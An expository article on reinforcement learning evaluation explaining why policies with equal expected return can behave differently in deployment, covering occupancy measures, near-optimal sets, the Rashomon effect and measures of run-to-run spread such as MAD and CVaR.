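# Unpredictability of learned policies: why equal reward does not mean equal behaviour in deployment

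## What does a policy's score measure?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to earn reward. Engineers use it to train robot controllers, programs that play video games and AI systems that carry out tasks on a computer. Training produces a *policy*, a rule (usually a neural network) that the agent uses to choose an action from what it observes. Developers mostly judge a policy by its score, the average total reward it earns over some test runs. This score describes only part of how the policy will behave in deployment. Two policies with the same score can do different things in the same situation, and a single policy can act differently from one run to the next. Sometimes a disturbance too small for any sensor to detect changes everything a robot does afterwards.

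### A walking robot

This section explains its terms using the Walker, a two-legged robot from the set of simulated control tasks described in *DeepMind Control Suite* (Tassa, Doron and colleagues, 2018). The Walker is confined to a vertical plane, so it can move forwards, backwards, up and down, but not sideways. The definitions are the standard ones given in *Part 1*, the opening chapter of OpenAI's tutorial on reinforcement learning.

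The *state* is a complete description of the world at one instant. For the Walker, it is 18 numbers for positions and velocities. The *observation* is what the agent receives, which may leave out part of the state. The Walker's observation has 24 numbers, including the torso's height and the orientation of the limbs. Tassa and colleagues designed nearly all the suite's tasks so that the state can be worked out from a single observation. This is rarely possible for real robots, which have noisy sensors. An *action* for the Walker is six numbers between −1 and 1, one for the torque at each joint.

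A deterministic policy returns the same action whenever it receives the same observation. A stochastic policy returns a probability distribution, often a bell curve centred on a torque for each joint, and the computer draws the action from it. In both cases, training sets the network's weights by trial and error, and nobody writes explicit rules for the robot's movements, such as when to bend the left knee.

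The agent acts, the simulator computes the next state, and the agent observes and acts again. The policy and environment form a *closed loop* because each responds to the other. The sequence of states and actions in one run (often called an episode or rollout) is a *trajectory*, $\tau = (s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \dots)$.

At every step the agent also receives a *reward*, a single number. The Walker's walking task rewards an upright torso, a minimum torso height and forward speed. *The Laplacian Keyboard* (2026) describes the reward in walking tasks from this suite as the product of an uprightness term and a speed term. If the Walker's reward follows this rule, with each term between 0 and 1, a robot earns nothing when it stands still or slides forward face down.

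The *return* is the total reward of one run. The simplest version adds up the rewards over a fixed number of steps. Another version multiplies each reward by a *discount factor* $\gamma$, a number slightly below 1, once for every step of delay:

$$R(\tau)=\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t} r_t$$

Discounting gives earlier rewards more weight than later ones, and it keeps an endless sum of rewards finite. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a common setting, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its undiscounted value, and one 500 steps away for less than 1%.

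Returns differ between runs. The simulator draws a fresh starting pose each time, a stochastic policy draws its actions, and in some environments the physics has a random element too. A policy therefore generates a whole distribution of trajectories, and its *expected return* is the average return over that distribution:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\big[R(\tau)\big]=\int_{\tau}P(\tau\mid\pi)\,R(\tau)$$

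$$P(\tau\mid\pi)=\rho_0(s_0)\prod_{t=0}^{T-1}P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)\,\pi(a_t\mid s_t)$$

The second line gives the probability of a trajectory of $T$ steps. It multiplies the probability of the starting state, $\rho_0(s_0)$, by the probability at each step that the policy picks that action and the probability that the action leads to that next state. The first line weights each trajectory's return by its probability and adds up the results. Standard reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest $J(\pi)$.

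### How developers produce a score

Developers estimate $J(\pi)$ for a walking robot by freezing the trained policy's weights, running the policy $N$ times in the simulator and averaging the returns. They can't compute it exactly because the integral runs over every trajectory the robot could take. In the Control Suite, a run lasts 1,000 steps and each step earns between 0 and 1, so scores fall between 0 and 1,000.

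The number of episodes, $N$, varies a lot. The evaluation function in Stable-Baselines3, an open-source library of learning algorithms, runs ten episodes by default and computes the mean and standard deviation of their undiscounted returns, according to the *Evaluation Helper* documentation page. The library's *Reinforcement Learning Tips and Tricks* recommends averaging over several test episodes, usually between 5 and 20. *Beyond Expected Return* (Flageat, Lim and Cully, 2023) puts common practice in research at around 200.

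The score also depends on whether the agent's actions are randomized during testing. Most algorithms add random noise to the agent's actions during training so that it tries new things, and developers test without that noise. For a stochastic policy, the library's evaluation function also uses deterministic actions unless the user asks otherwise, which often gives better results. If a team tests this way and then deploys the stochastic version, its score comes from a different policy than the one it deployed.

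Published scores are often averaged over several policies as well as over several runs of each policy. A *seed* is the number that fixes the random choices in a training or evaluation run. Changing only the training seed can change the result, so the library's advice is to train several times. The resulting average need not match the score of any policy that someone could install on a robot. *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Chan, Fishman and colleagues, 2019) has separate measures for variation across training runs, which a researcher needs to compare algorithms, and for variation across runs of one fixed policy, which are the ones needed by someone who has a single trained policy.

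A score has no meaning apart from its reward function. Gymnasium's *Walker2D* describes a very similar robot whose reward is a sum: one point for each step on which the robot is still upright, plus its forward speed in metres per second, minus a small penalty for large torques. A robot that learned only to stand still would score about 1,000 points in a full run under this rule, but zero under the product rule.

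### What the average leaves out

Adding up rewards loses the order in which they came. Suppose one Walker strides perfectly for 500 steps, falls over and stays down, while another shuffles along for all 1,000 steps at half the maximum reward. Both have a return of 500. With a discount factor of 0.99, the returns differ, at about 99 for the robot that falls and 50 for the one that shuffles. Tassa and colleagues' agents use discounted returns internally, but the benchmark reports plain totals, so training and testing can rank the same two policies differently. Each step's reward also combines posture and speed into one number, so a robot with perfect posture and a speed term of 0.5 earns exactly what a fast robot with an uprightness term of 0.5 earns.

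A policy's score also leaves out any behaviour that the reward does not measure. The Walker's reward, for example, does not measure which leg leads or how hard the feet land. Tassa and colleagues note that the suite's humanoid robot can solve its task with many styles of movement, including running backwards or sideways. They also warn that it is surprisingly easy to write a task with solutions that its designer did not expect. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) recommends measuring an agent's entire trajectory, not only its final result, because its reliability depends on how it acts along the way.

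Averaging also hides the variation between runs. Flageat and colleagues imagine a robot that cooks breakfast. One policy makes the best breakfast ever 85% of the time and burns the eggs the other 15%, or about once a week. Another makes a slightly plainer breakfast every day. The two policies have the same expected return, but most people would prefer the second. Infinitely many distributions of returns share any given mean. Running more tests does not help if the team still reports only the mean, because 10,000 runs estimate it far more precisely than ten do but it still doesn't show how often the robot burns the eggs.

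Finally, the score leaves out states that the policy never visits in testing. Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, sort states by which policies, if any, can reach them. On-policy states are those the agent meets with more than negligible probability when it follows its own policy from the usual starting points. Off-policy states are those that some other policy would reach but this one does not, such as lying on its back for a Walker that never falls. Unreachable states are physically sensible, but no policy can get to them from the starting points in training. An example is a Walker in mid-air, higher than its legs could throw it.

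The formula for $J(\pi)$ weights every trajectory by its probability under the policy, so a state that the policy reaches with probability zero contributes nothing. An engineer could change the network's output in all such states, even to full backward torque on every joint, without changing the expected return. Witty and colleagues call good performance in on-policy states "repetition" and regard it as the weakest form of generalisation. Developers measure repetition when they test a policy in the environment where they trained it. In deployment, a stranger may bump the robot, or the robot may start from a pose that the simulator never produced. Such a difference between training and deployment situations is a *distribution shift*, and a score from the training simulator is not direct evidence of how the policy will behave under one.

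### Three questions in the word "unpredictable"

People call a policy unpredictable for quite different reasons, and a test that settles one complaint can be irrelevant to another.

Sometimes people who call a policy unpredictable mean that it does not repeat itself. An operator can test this by giving the same Walker robot the same task twenty times and checking whether the returns agree and whether the robot takes the same path. Flageat and colleagues call this *policy reproducibility*, and they apply it to behaviour as well as to returns. Their kitchen robot might always finish the breakfast but fetch the ingredients by a new route each morning, which could make it a hazard to someone used to an earlier route. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, make a similar distinction for software agents built on language models. *Outcome consistency*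 is whether repeated runs of a task end the same way, and *trajectory consistency* is whether they take similar paths. They point out that two agents can have the same average accuracy even if one fails predictably on certain tasks and the other fails at random. The difference matters a great deal in deployment because an operator can withhold the tasks that an agent always fails, but if failures are random, someone has to check every result.

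A policy can pass that test perfectly and still react wildly to small changes. If the policy and simulator are both deterministic, the Walker follows exactly the same path every time it starts in exactly the same pose, so repeating the run reveals no variation. If the torso starts tilted by a thousandth of a degree, the new path may stay close to the old one or soon become completely different. *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Young and Pugeault, 2024) studies this kind of *perturbation*, a small deliberate change made to see what follows. It measures the effect with the Lyapunov exponent, the average exponential rate at which nearly identical trajectories separate. The paper's practical concern is that a real robot's sensors measure its state imperfectly. If small errors grow quickly, nobody can forecast where the robot will be some time later, even when the total reward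 barely changes. That may not matter to an owner who only needs the machine to keep walking across an empty field, but a safety engineer needs the forecast when the robot works in a warehouse full of people.

The third complaint is about choosing between policies. Suppose two training runs, identical except for the seed, each produce a Walker that scores 900. Both may behave consistently from episode to episode and withstand small pushes, yet one might catch a stumble with a long step where the other drops to its knees. *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2025) notes that when a task has several optimal policies, they typically visit different states or take different actions. In *Auditing Near-Optimal Policies Can Be Exponentially Hard*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026) study the *near-optimal set*, which contains all the policies whose expected return is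 within a chosen margin of the best. These policies may earn the same reward but differ in rare states or in safety-critical behaviour. Shihab and colleagues compare them using occupancy measures, which record how often a policy visits each state and takes each action there, with later visits discounted.

This matters most when a team replaces a policy that is already in service. Suppose a company retrains its Walker after changing the motor and gets the same score as before. The company's incident records, safety tests and operators' expectations of the robot's behaviour are all based on the old policy. The matching score gives no reason to assume that any of them apply to the new one.

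Rabanser and colleagues use "predictability" in a different sense, which can mislead readers of this literature. They mean whether an agent can recognise when it is likely to fail, so that it succeeds on about 80% of the tasks for which it reports 80% confidence. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* uses the word the same way. An agent could do well by that standard even if it succeeded and failed at random on every task, as long as its stated confidence matched its success rate.

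## How can two policies earn the same return and act differently?

Expected return is a single number, but describing what a policy does takes many numbers. In a small environment, we can calculate exactly how much of a policy's behaviour the return does not determine.

### From visits to return

The calculation uses the policy's occupancy measure, the discounted record of its visits. This is a list with one number for every pair of a state $s$ and an action $a$, and a visit $t$ steps into the run counts as $\gamma^t$ of a visit. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, define it as

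$$\eta^{\pi}(s,a)=\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,P(s_t=s,\,a_t=a\mid\pi)$$

Milosevic and Scherf (2025), in *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning*, multiply every entry by $1-\gamma$, which makes the entries add up to 1. If someone stops the robot with probability $1-\gamma$ at each step, the entry for $s$ and $a$ is then the probability that the robot is in state $s$ and taking action $a$ when it is stopped.

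The expected return follows in two steps. The average of a sum equals the sum of the averages, so each time step contributes its average reward multiplied by its discount. All the terms for one state and action earn the same reward $r(s,a)$, so they can be grouped together:

$$J(\pi)=\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\sum_{s,a}P(s_t=s,\,a_t=a\mid\pi)\,r(s,a)=\sum_{s,a}\eta^{\pi}(s,a)\,r(s,a)$$

The expected return is therefore a weighted sum of visits, with the rewards as weights. It is linear in the occupancy measure, so an occupancy measure halfway between two others has a return halfway between theirs. *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (2024) points out that the return is not linear in the policy itself. A new action in one state can change how often the robot reaches all the other states.

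### How much freedom does a score leave?

Many lists of numbers are not the occupancy measure of any policy, because a robot can only be in a state if it started there or arrived there. For every state, the visits must satisfy

$$\sum_{a}\eta(s,a)=\rho_0(s)+\gamma\sum_{s',a'}P(s\mid s',a')\,\eta(s',a')$$

The left side is the discounted number of visits to $s$. The right side adds the probability of starting in $s$ to the discounted number of arrivals.

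With $S$ states and $A$ actions, an occupancy measure has $S \times A$ entries, which must satisfy one equation for each state. That leaves $SA - S = S(A-1)$ dimensions. A policy has the same number of free choices, because its $A$ action probabilities in each state must add up to 1, leaving $A-1$ free. Karwowski and colleagues prove that the possible occupancy measures form a polytope, a solid with flat faces, in a space of this dimension. Its corners are the occupancy measures of deterministic policies.

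In an environment with 10 states and 4 actions, an occupancy measure has 40 entries, and the equations remove 10 dimensions, leaving 30. Fixing the return adds one more linear equation, so the occupancy measures with that return fill a 29-dimensional slice of the polytope. With two states and two actions, the polytope is a polygon, and the occupancy measures with a given return lie on a straight line across it.

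This count holds if every state is reachable under some policy and the chosen return lies strictly between the worst and the best possible. At the best possible return, the slice shrinks to a face, an edge or a single corner of the polytope. If it is a single corner, the optimal occupancy measure is unique.

A unique optimum does little to determine which policy a developer gets if training stops slightly short of it. Suppose the best policy has an expected return of 100, another policy has 60, and the developer accepts anything of 99 or more. An occupancy measure made of 97.5% of the best policy's and 2.5% of the other's has a return of exactly 99, and some policy has that occupancy measure because the polytope contains every mixture of its points. A small enough share of any other policy, including a dangerous one, can be mixed in the same way. The near-optimal set therefore extends in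 all 30 dimensions, even when the optimum is a single point.

It may not extend very far, though. In this example, the blended policy still spends 97.5% of its discounted time as the best policy does. The number of dimensions is the number of possible kinds of difference, while the size of each difference depends on how much it reduces reward. Some differences don't reduce reward at all, and those can be as large as the environment allows.

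For a robot like the Walker, whose positions and torques vary continuously, the space of possible policies has infinitely many dimensions. A neural network with a fixed number of weights can represent only some of those policies, but it usually has many thousands of weights, and requiring a particular return imposes only one equation on them.

### A robot with two routes

A hospital robot might carry medicine from the pharmacy to a ward along either of two corridors, each four moves long. After two moves, one corridor passes the top of an open staircase, and the other has a door that stays open throughout training. The robot earns 10 points when it reaches the ward and nothing otherwise, and the discount factor is $\gamma = 0.9$.

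The reward comes on the fourth move, after three steps of delay, so both routes have a return of $10 \times 0.9^3 = 7.29$. Their occupancy measures are different. A robot that always takes the staircase route has 0.81 discounted visits to the top of the stairs, and one that always takes the door route has none. A robot that tosses a fair coin at the pharmacy to choose its route has 0.405. Its expected return is also 7.29, and it would be the same with a biased coin.

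After deployment, someone closes the door. The staircase robot still earns 7.29, but a door-route robot's return depends on what its network does in front of a closed door, which it never encountered in training. One network might push against the door until the run ends. Another might turn back and take the stairs, reaching the ward on its eighth move for a return of $10 \times 0.9^7 = 4.78$. (This assumes that its observation includes a signal that it has met a closed door, so that it does not turn round again.)

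| Policy | Return in training | Discounted visits to the top of the stairs in training | Return with the door closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staircase route | 7.29 | 0.81 | 7.29 |
| Door route, pushes against a closed door | 7.29 | 0 | 0 |
| Door route, turns back at a closed door | 7.29 | 0 | 4.78 |

The two door-route policies have identical occupancy measures in training. No reward function, however detailed, could give them different returns there.

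If passers-by knock the robot down the stairs on one in a hundred trips along the staircase route, its expected return falls only from 7.29 to 7.22. The reward does not count damage to the robot or injury to anyone standing below, so this serious hazard appears only as a 1% loss in expected return.

Kumar, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *One Solution is Not All You Need*, measured this kind of separation on simulated robots. Their method trains several policies at once and gives each a bonus for visiting states that set it apart from the others, but only while its return stays within a chosen margin of the best. In one test, five policies steered a running robot called HalfCheetah to a goal. Without any disturbance, their returns ranged from −72 to −133, where numbers closer to zero are better. When the researchers applied a force of 300 to one joint for a few steps early in the run, the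 returns ranged from −223 to −1,239.

The undisturbed returns predicted the disturbed ones poorly. The policy with the best undisturbed return ranked fourth of five at a force of 300, and the policy with the worst ranked first at a force of 500. Policies with fairly similar undisturbed returns can therefore react very differently to a push. These policies were trained with a method designed to make them different, however, so the result doesn't show how far ordinary training runs diverge.

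Kumar and colleagues also prove that every deterministic policy in the near-optimal set is optimal in some altered version of the environment. A developer who knows nothing about how deployment will differ from training therefore has no general reason to prefer one of these policies to another.

### Where equal scores come from

The simplest case is a tie, where different actions lead to the same return. Shihab and colleagues count the shortest paths for an agent walking from one corner of a square grid to the opposite one. On a 6 × 6 grid, each of these paths has five moves right and five moves down, and the order doesn't affect the return. There are 252 such paths, and 3,432 on an 8 × 8 grid.

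A developer can easily miss that two policies earn the same return, because one training run produces only one policy. *Diversity-Inducing Policy Gradient* (2019) describes a task in which an agent must get around a pit, and either side works equally well. One standard algorithm, restarted several times with random settings, found only one route. The paper's method, which rewards policies for differing from each other, found both.

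Policies can also act differently when their returns are only nearly equal. *Discovering Policies with DOMiNO* (2022) searches for varied policies that each keep at least a set fraction of the best return. It mostly uses the same suite of tasks as the Walker, where different solutions correspond to different gaits. With the fraction set at 0.9, it found ten policies for one task, and a lower fraction allowed more variety. Different behaviours can also earn equal scores because rewards are added up and averaged, as with the falling and shuffling Walkers and the two breakfast policies described earlier.

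Policies can also differ in behaviour that has no effect on the reward. Shihab and colleagues construct an environment in which a corridor leads to one of many rooms, chosen at random, and the agent walks round a loop in whichever room it enters. Each policy behaves normally in every room but one, where it takes an unusual action. The action changes neither the reward nor the next state, so all the policies are optimal. They built this example to show how hard it can be to audit a set of near-optimal policies, and few real tasks are so neatly arranged. But a delivery robot that sounds its horn outside one bedroom would be a similar case if its reward depended only on arrival times.

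The remaining source is states that training never reached, such as the closed door. A neural network produces an action for every observation, and where training gave it no feedback, that action depends on its random initial weights and on what it learned elsewhere. *Robust Reward Design* notes that many policies can have the same occupancy measure. These policies differ only in states they do not visit. According to *The Geometry of Memoryless Stochastic Policy Optimization in Infinite-Horizon POMDPs* (2021), each policy has its own occupancy measure if every policy visits every state with positive probability. A deterministic robot on a fixed route does not meet that condition.

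### The Rashomon effect

Statisticians met the same problem in models that only make predictions. Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures*, called it the *Rashomon effect*, after a Japanese film in which four witnesses to a crime report the same facts but tell very different stories. Suppose a statistician wants to predict an outcome from the best five of 30 variables. There are about 140,000 ways to choose five, and there are generally many equations with errors within 1% of the lowest. These equations use different variables, so they lead to different conclusions about which variables are important. Breiman also trained a small neural network 100 times from random initial weights and found 32 distinct solutions with about the same test error.

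Researchers have used the term "Rashomon effect" for several different things. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, distinguish the number of near-optimal models, how often those models disagree on individual cases, and whether they use different evidence when they agree. They trained pools of 100 classifiers, varying one source of randomness at a time. Varying only the initial weights often produced fewer near-optimal networks than varying only the order of the training data, yet the predictions of those networks disagreed more. The size of a near-optimal set is therefore a poor measure of how differently its members behave.

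*Underspecification* is a closely related idea about unfamiliar data. *Predicting is not Understanding* (Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad, 2022) gives the example of an image classifier trained on photographs of birds in nature and cars in cities. It can label them correctly using either the object or the background. Both strategies are equally accurate on similar photographs, but only using the object works for a bird in a street. Teney and colleagues conclude that a developer cannot tell from accuracy on familiar data which model will do better on unfamiliar data without making further assumptions.

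In work on policies, the Rashomon effect usually means that policies perform equally well but behave differently. In *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Gross, Betten and Spieker instead use the term for policies that behave identically but rely on different features of the state.

### Identical behaviour from different networks

The researchers used a simulated taxi that has to complete five passenger jobs without running out of fuel. After the first job, passengers and destinations appear at random among four locations. The researchers computed an optimal policy with a program called a model checker and recorded its action in every state. They then trained 100 neural networks to copy those actions, each with a different random seed.

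The researchers computed everything that each network could do, because passengers vary from run to run and test drives could not establish that two networks behaved identically. Their software starts in the initial state, finds the network's action, adds every state that could follow, and repeats this for each new state until no more appear. This produces a complete map of the states the taxi can reach, with the probability of every transition. Two policies with the same map visit the same states with the same probabilities and have the same occupancy measures.

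The 100 networks fell into ten groups with different maps. The largest group had 82 networks, which all completed the five jobs with certainty. The other 18 failed at least some of the time, even though they had learned from the same complete set of correct actions.

The researchers measured how strongly each of the ten state features influenced the output of each network in the group of 82. The ranking of the features differed between networks. For example, the second most influential feature was the fuel level in some networks and the taxi's horizontal position in others.

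The researchers then tested five of these networks by requiring the taxi to complete more jobs than in training. The table gives the probability of completing them all.

| Policy | 5 jobs | 6 jobs | 7 jobs | 8 jobs | 9 or 10 jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Network 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.23 | 0 |
| Network 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Network 4 | 1 | 0.875 | 0.176 | 0 | 0 |
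| Network 5 | 1 | 1 | 0.94 | 0 | 0 |
| One network picked at random | 1 | 0.875 | 0.423 | 0.046 | 0 |
| Majority vote of all five | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

With seven jobs, one network always succeeded and two always failed, although the three were indistinguishable when doing five. A majority vote among the networks succeeded every time with up to seven jobs, much better than picking a network at random. With eight jobs, the vote always failed and a random pick did very slightly better.

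Gross and colleagues also tried a looser combination, which permits any action that at least one of the five networks would choose. Model checking showed that these permitted actions still included a perfect policy for every task of up to ten jobs, and the search covered only 6,209 states, compared with 72,064 in the full environment. But this combination is not a finished policy, because someone still has to choose among the permitted actions, and the model checker can do so only with an exact model of the new task.

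The paper attributes the networks' divergence to their internal differences. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't show that the feature rankings caused the divergence. The training data contained no taxis still driving after a fifth job, so the networks could differ in that state for any number of reasons. A comparison with networks that share the same ranking would help to settle the question. Whatever the cause, the experiment shows that policies can behave identically in training and still behave differently when the task changes.

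### When a reward does fix behaviour

A reward can still determine what a policy does. For every corner of a polytope, some linear function is highest only at that corner, so some reward makes that corner's occupancy measure the only optimal one.

In the hospital example, the developer could subtract one point each time the robot passes the top of the stairs. The staircase route's return then falls to 6.48, so the optimal robot always takes the door route. The penalty also has to be large compared with the shortfall the developer will accept. If any return within 0.1 of the best is good enough, a robot can still take the stairs on about 12% of its trips. With a penalty of ten points, that share falls to about 1.2%.

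A developer with many concerns needs many such terms. Comparing policies on several rewards helps in the same way, because each independent reward on which two policies must match removes one more dimension in which they can differ. In the environment with 10 states and 4 actions, guaranteeing that the occupancy measures are the same would take 30 independent rewards.

Shihab and colleagues propose a shortcut for developers who already have an optimal policy they trust. It subtracts a penalty from each policy's return, proportional to the distance between that policy's occupancy measure and the trusted policy's. The trusted policy has the highest possible return and no penalty, so any other policy's penalized return is lower by at least the size of its penalty. If the developer accepts a shortfall of at most $\alpha$ and the penalty has strength $\lambda$, the accepted policy's occupancy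 measure is within $\alpha/\lambda$ of the trusted policy's.

The researchers checked this on the 252 shortest paths of the 6 × 6 grid, with $\alpha = 0.01$. A penalty of strength 0.02 left 16 acceptable paths, 0.05 left two, and 0.10 left only the trusted path. They note that many training algorithms include a term for the randomness of a policy's actions, but this term would not break the ties because all the paths are equally deterministic.

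The method requires a trustworthy policy to start from and a reliable way to estimate distances between occupancy measures. Estimating those distances is much harder for a robot than for a small grid. The method also doesn't solve the closed-door problem, because the robot never encounters a closed door in training. The developer would have to close the door in some training runs.

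## How much can one policy vary from run to run?

Running a trained policy 100 times gives 100 returns, which approximate the policy's *return distribution*. The usual score is only the mean of that distribution. In *Let's Play Again*, Clary, Foley and colleagues (2019) measured these distributions for programs that play Atari games. They trained three algorithms on each of five games, using ten seeds for each combination, then froze every policy and had it play its game 100 times.

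In Breakout, the scores covered nearly the whole range possible on the game's first level. The mean was 209.3, with a standard error of 3.2. A standard error measures how precisely the mean has been estimated. It shrinks as the number of runs grows, so it can be small even when the scores vary widely. Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call it a misuse to report standard errors as variation. If the Breakout standard error was calculated from all 1,000 games, the standard deviation of the individual scores was about 100, or about half the mean.

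In the game Q\*bert, the scores of policies trained with one of the algorithms had two peaks, and the mean of 2,425 was among the least common scores. The other two algorithms didn't produce two peaks, so the game alone probably doesn't explain the pattern. Clary and colleagues also warn against choosing the policy with the highest single score, because that tends to select erratic policies, which have more extreme highs than steady ones with the same mean.

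### Where the variation comes from

Imperfect sensors and actuators can also make a robot like the Walker behave differently from run to run. The policy may respond to a slightly wrong tilt reading, or request one torque while the motor delivers another. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) notes that some robot policies can produce different action sequences from the same instruction and initial set-up.

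Flageat and colleagues also consider noise in the reward signal and in the policy's own weights. They point out that some kinds of noise affect all policies equally. If a faulty sensor adds the same random error to every reward, all return distributions widen by the same amount, which gives no reason to prefer one policy over another. Varied starting poses can affect policies unequally, because one Walker may recover from an awkward start that makes another fall. A developer might have to choose between a high mean and consistent results only in environments with this unequal kind of noise.

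The computer running the test can also add variation. Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby (2026), in *Beyond Infraction Scores*, ran one driving scenario five times in the CARLA simulator with the same traffic seed and got two different outcomes, with driving scores of 53.7 and 32.2. The runs matched exactly until a collision, when the physics engine diverged. *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021) had already identified collisions and the load on the computer as causes of such differences in CARLA. In *Analyzing the Impact of Simulation Fidelity on the Evaluation of Autonomous Driving* (2026), 30 repeats of an identical simulation gave varying results even without sensor noise, partly because the simulation's components run asynchronously and their computing times fluctuate.

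A developer can find out which source causes the variation by holding the others fixed. Bulat and colleagues could do this for a warehouse robot because their second simulator, Isaac Sim, reproduces runs bit for bit. Any difference between repeated runs there came from the policy's random sampling.

Researchers often don't separate the sources of variation between runs. In *How VLAs (Really) Work In Open-World Environments*, Rasouli, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested the policy that won a 2025 competition for simulated household robots. They used its published weights and seeds, ran ten trials on each of 50 tasks, and compared their scores with the official ones. The gap exceeded 27% on three tasks: storing food, assembling gift baskets and sorting household items. They suspect that small changes in lighting and shadows between simulator runs partly explain the gap.

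However, gaps of this size are not very surprising with so few trials. Two sets of ten fair coin tosses differ by three or more heads about a quarter of the time, and on many tasks this robot tended to either succeed or fail completely. The gaps are good evidence of randomness somewhere in the closed loop, but weak evidence of a systematic difference between the two test set-ups.

### Measuring the spread

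Flageat and colleagues propose to measure policy reproducibility with the *median absolute deviation* (MAD). For a set of returns $R$, it is

$$\mathrm{MAD}=\operatorname{median}\big(|R-\operatorname{median}(R)|\big)$$

The *median absolute deviation* is the median distance between each run's return and the median return. Half the runs fall within this distance of the median. The researchers prefer it to the standard deviation because a few unusual runs barely affect it. Another option is the *interquartile range*, the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles.

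To compare policies, they combine performance and spread into a *lower confidence bound*:

$$\mathrm{LCB}(\pi)=P_\pi-\alpha\,\sigma_\pi$$

Here $P_\pi$ is the mean return, $\sigma_\pi$ is the MAD, and $\alpha$ is a penalty weight. With $\alpha=0$ the bound equals the mean. The weight does not affect training, so the user can choose it after seeing the results.

Their experiments compared two kinds of training algorithm on HalfCheetah and a four-legged robot called Ant. Soft actor-critic (SAC) and a related method, TD3, train a second network to predict future reward and use it to improve the policy. *Evolution strategies* make many random changes to the policy's weights and move the weights towards the changes that raised the return. They also built a variant of evolution strategies that rewards a low standard deviation across 32 repeated runs as well as a high mean. They trained each algorithm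 with ten seeds and ran every final policy 256 times, with the same kind of noise in testing as in training. They switched off SAC's random action choice for the tests, which removes one source of variation.

On Ant with varied starting states, SAC had a mean return of 7,269 and evolution strategies 5,306. With $\alpha=2{,}000$, SAC's bound is lower, at 3,646 compared with 4,627 for evolution strategies. The paper presents this as a trade-off between performance and reproducibility.

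A penalty weight of 2,000 is enormous, however. SAC's MAD was only 1.70, about 0.02% of its mean return, and evolution strategies had 0.31. SAC falls behind only if the user would give up roughly 1,400 points of mean return to reduce the MAD by one point. Hardly anyone would accept that exchange. The paper's appendix repeats the comparison with other measures of spread, and they give a very different impression of the same policies:

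| Measure of spread | SAC | Evolution strategies | Penalty weight at which SAC falls behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median absolute deviation | 1.70 | 0.31 | about 1,400 |
| Interquartile range | about 89 | about 25 | about 31 |
| Standard deviation | about 770 | about 52 | about 2.7 |

The last two rows follow from the bounds in the appendix. They are approximate, because the paper averages over only the middle half of the ten training runs.

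If SAC's returns followed a bell curve, a MAD of 1.70 would imply a standard deviation of about 2.5, not 770. Most runs must have had almost identical returns, while a few did far worse. For example, if one run in 22 lost half its return, the mean, median and standard deviation would all be close to the reported values. A user who dislikes that risk could reasonably prefer evolution strategies, but the MAD does not show the risk.

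The trade-off also depends on the robot and the noise. On Ant with noisy sensors, evolution strategies had both a higher mean return than SAC (4,594 against −184) and a much smaller spread. On HalfCheetah with varied starting states, SAC's mean was more than twice as high (5,656 against 2,457), and the two methods had nearly the same spread by either the MAD or the standard deviation. On the same robot, the ordinary version of evolution strategies had a larger MAD than TD3 under four of the five kinds of noise, so the paper's description of evolution strategies as consistently more reproducible holds for Ant but not for HalfCheetah.

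### Testing the measures on the breakfast robot

Suppose the unreliable breakfast robot in the paper's example earns 10 on the 85% of days when it cooks perfectly and 0 on the 15% when it burns the eggs. Its mean reward is 8.5, the same as that of the plainer cook, which earns 8.5 every day.

The unreliable robot's median return is 10, and 85% of its runs return exactly that, so its MAD is 0. Its 25th and 75th percentiles are also both 10, so its interquartile range is 0 too. By these measures it is perfectly reproducible, even though it would burn about 38 breakfasts in a test of 256. The lower confidence bound is 8.5 for both robots, whatever the penalty weight. The MAD of such a robot stays at 0 until it fails half the time, and its interquartile range stays at 0 until it fails a quarter of the time.

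Flageat and colleagues suggest replacing the mean with the median when there are few test runs, again to limit the influence of outliers. This makes matters worse, because the unreliable robot's bound rises to 10 and the robot now beats the plain cook. Ignoring outliers makes sense when they are measurement errors, but a burnt breakfast is a real event, and the one the owner most wants to know about.

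The standard deviation, about 3.6, does reveal the problem, but it treats good and bad surprises alike. A robot that usually earns 7 and occasionally 17 would look just as worrying. Tanaka and Mahmood recommend the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile, which they use to compare separate training runs. For the breakfast robot, this range is 10, the full distance between success and failure, but it would miss a failure that happened on fewer than 5% of days.

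### Looking at the worst runs

*Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) is a measure from finance that looks only at the bad end of the distribution. It is the average return over the worst share $q$ of runs:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_q=\frac{1}{q}\int_0^q F^{-1}(u)\,du$$

The term $F^{-1}(u)$ is the return at quantile $u$, so $F^{-1}(0.5)$ is the median. A developer with 100 runs and $q=0.1$ sorts the returns and averages the lowest ten.

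The unreliable robot burns the eggs in all of its worst 10% of runs, so its CVaR at the 10% level is 0. In its worst 25% of runs, 15 of every 25 breakfasts are burnt and score 0, while the other 10 are perfect and score 10, so its CVaR at the 25% level is 4.

| Measure | Robot that burns 15% of breakfasts | Plain but steady robot |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| Median | 10 | 8.5 |
| Standard deviation | 3.6 | 0 |
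| Median absolute deviation | 0 | 0 |
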